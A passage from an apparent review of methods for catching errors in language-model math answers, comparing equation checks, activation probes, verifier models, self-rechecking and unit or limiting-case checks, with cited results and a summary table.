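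Comparing exact answers can also cause false alarms when the same answer appears in two forms. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews errors by software that marks model answers against known ones. In an audit of 226,000 answers that such software had rejected, 38.5% were right, and most of these differed only in language, format or notation. A looser comparison accepts some wrong answers. One program accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more, a tolerance of at most 0.01%.

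### Checking each equation as the model writes it

The real-time equation checks in *Catch It Where It Happens* require very little extra computation. Each takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the model's corrections lengthen its answers by 6% to 7%. On 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma 4 12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B.

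Depending on the model, the software found a false equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers. Between 21% and 51% of those became correct when the software intervened. The software also flagged steps in correct answers, so the net benefit was smaller, with accuracy across all flagged answers rising by 6 to 10 percentage points.

The software flagged at least 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers, but only 38% of its answers were wrong without the checks, so at least about a quarter of the right answers must have contained a flagged step. Some of these flags may be false alarms, since an equation can hold only under conditions stated elsewhere in the problem. Others may be real slips that the model would have corrected by itself.

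Equation checks and estimates have opposite strengths. Software would reject 175 + 140 + 280 = 695, which a rough estimate would pass. But it would accept (8 + 4)/2 = 6 in a problem about pipes filling a tank, because the arithmetic is correct even though averaging is the wrong method. The software checks each equation without reference to the problem, so it can't detect a misreading, however large its effect on the answer.

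It also depends on the model writing its steps as equations. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a similar filter for choosing training examples. That filter passes a solution if it finds no equation to test. It requires only 80% of the equations to hold, so a solution with one false equation in five still passes.

### Detecting errors inside the model

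In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) looked for signs of error in a model's internal activity. They had Gemma 2 2B add two three-digit numbers and trained small probes on its activity just before it wrote the answer. One probe predicted the first digit of the model's answer, and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer. Both probes were usually right, even when the model was about to make a mistake, so a mismatch between them signals an error.

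Detectors built this way, and some variants, correctly judged over 90% of answers in a set where half were wrong. They correctly judged 80% to 90% of the steps in word problems that need only addition.

In a test of whether this could help the model, a detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of those were wrong. Roughly half of all the steps were wrong, so the detector caught about 50% of the wrong steps and flagged about 6% of the correct ones. At the same rates, if only 5% of steps were wrong, as might be the case with a better model, about 70% of the flags would be false alarms.

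The model then redid each flagged step after a message such as "That step looks suspicious." It corrected at most 21 of the 178 flagged errors (11.8%), though with most of the messages it left every correct step unchanged. The equation checks led to more corrections, perhaps because they can show the model the two values that should have matched.

A probe that predicts the leading digit can catch errors such as 633 instead of 833, which would pass an estimate check with α at 50%. But it can't tell whether the model is adding the right numbers. A probe trained on whether the final answer is right might do better at that. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such probes to judge the intermediate answers of reasoning models. Using the probes to stop reasoning early cut token use by 24% without reducing accuracy. Both kinds of probe require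 access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give customers.

### Verifiers and rechecking

A verifier is a model trained or prompted to judge solutions. *AgentV-RL* (2026) has its verifier work through a solution forwards and backwards, while *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) uses separate prompts for mathematics, logic, facts and unit conversions. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) leaves calculation errors out of its verifier's instructions because software can often handle them. A verifier processes the problem as well as the solution, so it can catch a misreading of the problem, although it may misread the problem in the same way.

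*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the most recent breakdown of what verifiers miss, sorts the mistakes that two models made when judging proofs rather than word problems.

| | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs accepted | 112 | 251 |
| of which with an unjustified leap | 45.5% | 39.8% |
| of which with a computational error | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| of which with a misread problem | 9.8% | 13.1% |
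| Sound proofs rejected | 95 | 17 |

GPT-5.5 was stricter, and almost all its wrong rejections came from penalising sound proofs too harshly. The percentages show that even a strong model can overlook a miscalculation or a misreading when it can read the whole argument. Because they depend on how common each kind of flaw was, they can't be used to tell which kind is hardest to detect.

Reasoning models already check much of their own work. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps in solutions from four such models. Often a third or more of the steps reflected on earlier reasoning. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, 40% to 58% of these reflections rechecked an earlier result, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed it. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that, with few exceptions, reflections corrected a wrong answer in less than 2% of cases.

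A check can be useful even if it confirms most results. If 90% of intermediate results are right, a perfect check will confirm 90% of them. Confirmation rates also vary, and in a separate collection of 10,000 rechecks, about 30% found or corrected an error.

Suppressing the rechecks is a better test of their value. When Long and colleagues suppressed all rechecks, average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model, and solutions became 11% to 13% shorter. Suppressing only those that had rarely helped in similar situations made solutions 8% to 9% shorter and kept average accuracy within a point of the original.

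Reasoning models may already use estimates in some of their rechecking. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) lists estimating bounds as one way models verify a result. A test of adding an estimate check to a reasoning model should therefore count only the errors that remain after the model's own rechecks.

### Units, signs and limiting cases

Checking units requires neither a second solution nor an estimate. A physics equation can be right only if both sides have the same units. For example, the buoyant force on an object in a fluid is the fluid's density times gravitational acceleration times the volume displaced. Multiplying kg/m³ by m/s² and m³ gives kg·m/s², the unit of force. A formula without the volume would fail this check. But *Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) points out that an equation with matching units can still be wrong, because a factor such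 as 4π has no unit and can go missing unnoticed.

In word problems, too, a unit check catches only errors that change the units. The college has six students per professor, so multiplying 600 students by 6 gives students squared per professor, and a unit check would reject the answer of 3,600 professors. But the average of two filling times is still in hours, and forgetting the factor of 0.85 for women doesn't change the units of the kidney formula.

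Checking an answer's sign is even simpler. One line of code that rejects negative answers would have caught both the −$60 monthly pass and the −167.6-foot tree.

Limiting cases can catch formulas that pass both checks. As the small pipe's flow drops to zero, the filling time should approach 4 hours, the time for the large pipe alone, but the average of the two times grows without limit. As the plane's return speed increases, the average speed for the round trip should approach 300 miles per hour, twice the outward speed, but the simple average, which produced the wrong answer of 225, also grows without limit.

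When the precise pipeline produces equations or a program, software can substitute an extreme value. The model or a programmer still has to choose a useful case and know what the result should be.

There is little evidence of how well unit and scale checks work on language-model answers. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) lists such a check among five things a verifier can do, and gives mixing up hours and minutes as a typical error. It suggests software could do part of this work. It also describes a case where verification replaced a right answer to a common-sense question with a plausible wrong one. *Catch It Where It Happens* mentions unit checks only as a possible extension.

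### Which check catches which error

The table shows which errors each method should catch. M marks a measured result, and I marks an inference from how the method works. A small slip is an error of up to about 20%, whatever its cause.

| Method | Translation error | Arithmetic error | Unit or scale error | Small slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate check | Large ones that the estimate doesn't repeat (I) | Large ones (I) | Most (I) | Very few (I) |
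| Self-consistency | Occasional misreadings but not habitual ones (I) | Many, though some remain (M) | Occasional ones (I) | As many as large errors (I) |
| Recovering a hidden number | Those not repeated in reverse (I) | Most (I) | Those not repeated in reverse (I) | Most (I) |
| Programs written from text solutions | Some, but many remain (M) | Nearly all (M) | Some (I) | Mainly arithmetic ones (I) |
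| Real-time equation checks | None (I) | Those written as equations (M) | False conversions written as equations (I) | Arithmetic ones written as equations (I) |
| Probes for arithmetic errors | None (I) | About half, in addition (M) | None (I) | Those that change the leading digit (I) |
| Verifier models | Some missed, in proofs (M) | Some missed, in proofs (M) | Some (I) | Some (I) |
| Rechecking by reasoning models | Some (I) | Some (M) | Some (I) | Some (I) |
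| Units, signs and limiting cases | Those that break a rule (I) | Very few (I) | Mismatched units (I) | Wrong formulas that fail in a limiting case (I) |

Every entry for the estimate check is an inference, because Piehl and colleagues didn't report which errors it flagged. If the inferences are right, an estimate works best alongside a check of the arithmetic. Equation checks and arithmetic probes catch small slips with little computation, but they don't test the calculation against the problem, so they pass a correct calculation of the wrong quantity. An estimate takes one more model call and can catch that kind of error if the error changes the answer enough.

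Voting, working backwards and verifiers also take the problem into account, and they can catch errors too small for an estimate to reveal. But they usually take more computation, and a second full solution can contain its own errors in the details. An estimate has an advantage when the exact work is long or the numbers are awkward, provided the model approximates instead of solving the whole problem again.

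Estimate checks have the clearest advantage when a large program's output is hard to check in any other way, as with the simulation that left out the current. That simulation had no written sums to test, and a vote would have required writing the whole program several times, whereas a rough estimate of the drift takes one multiplication.
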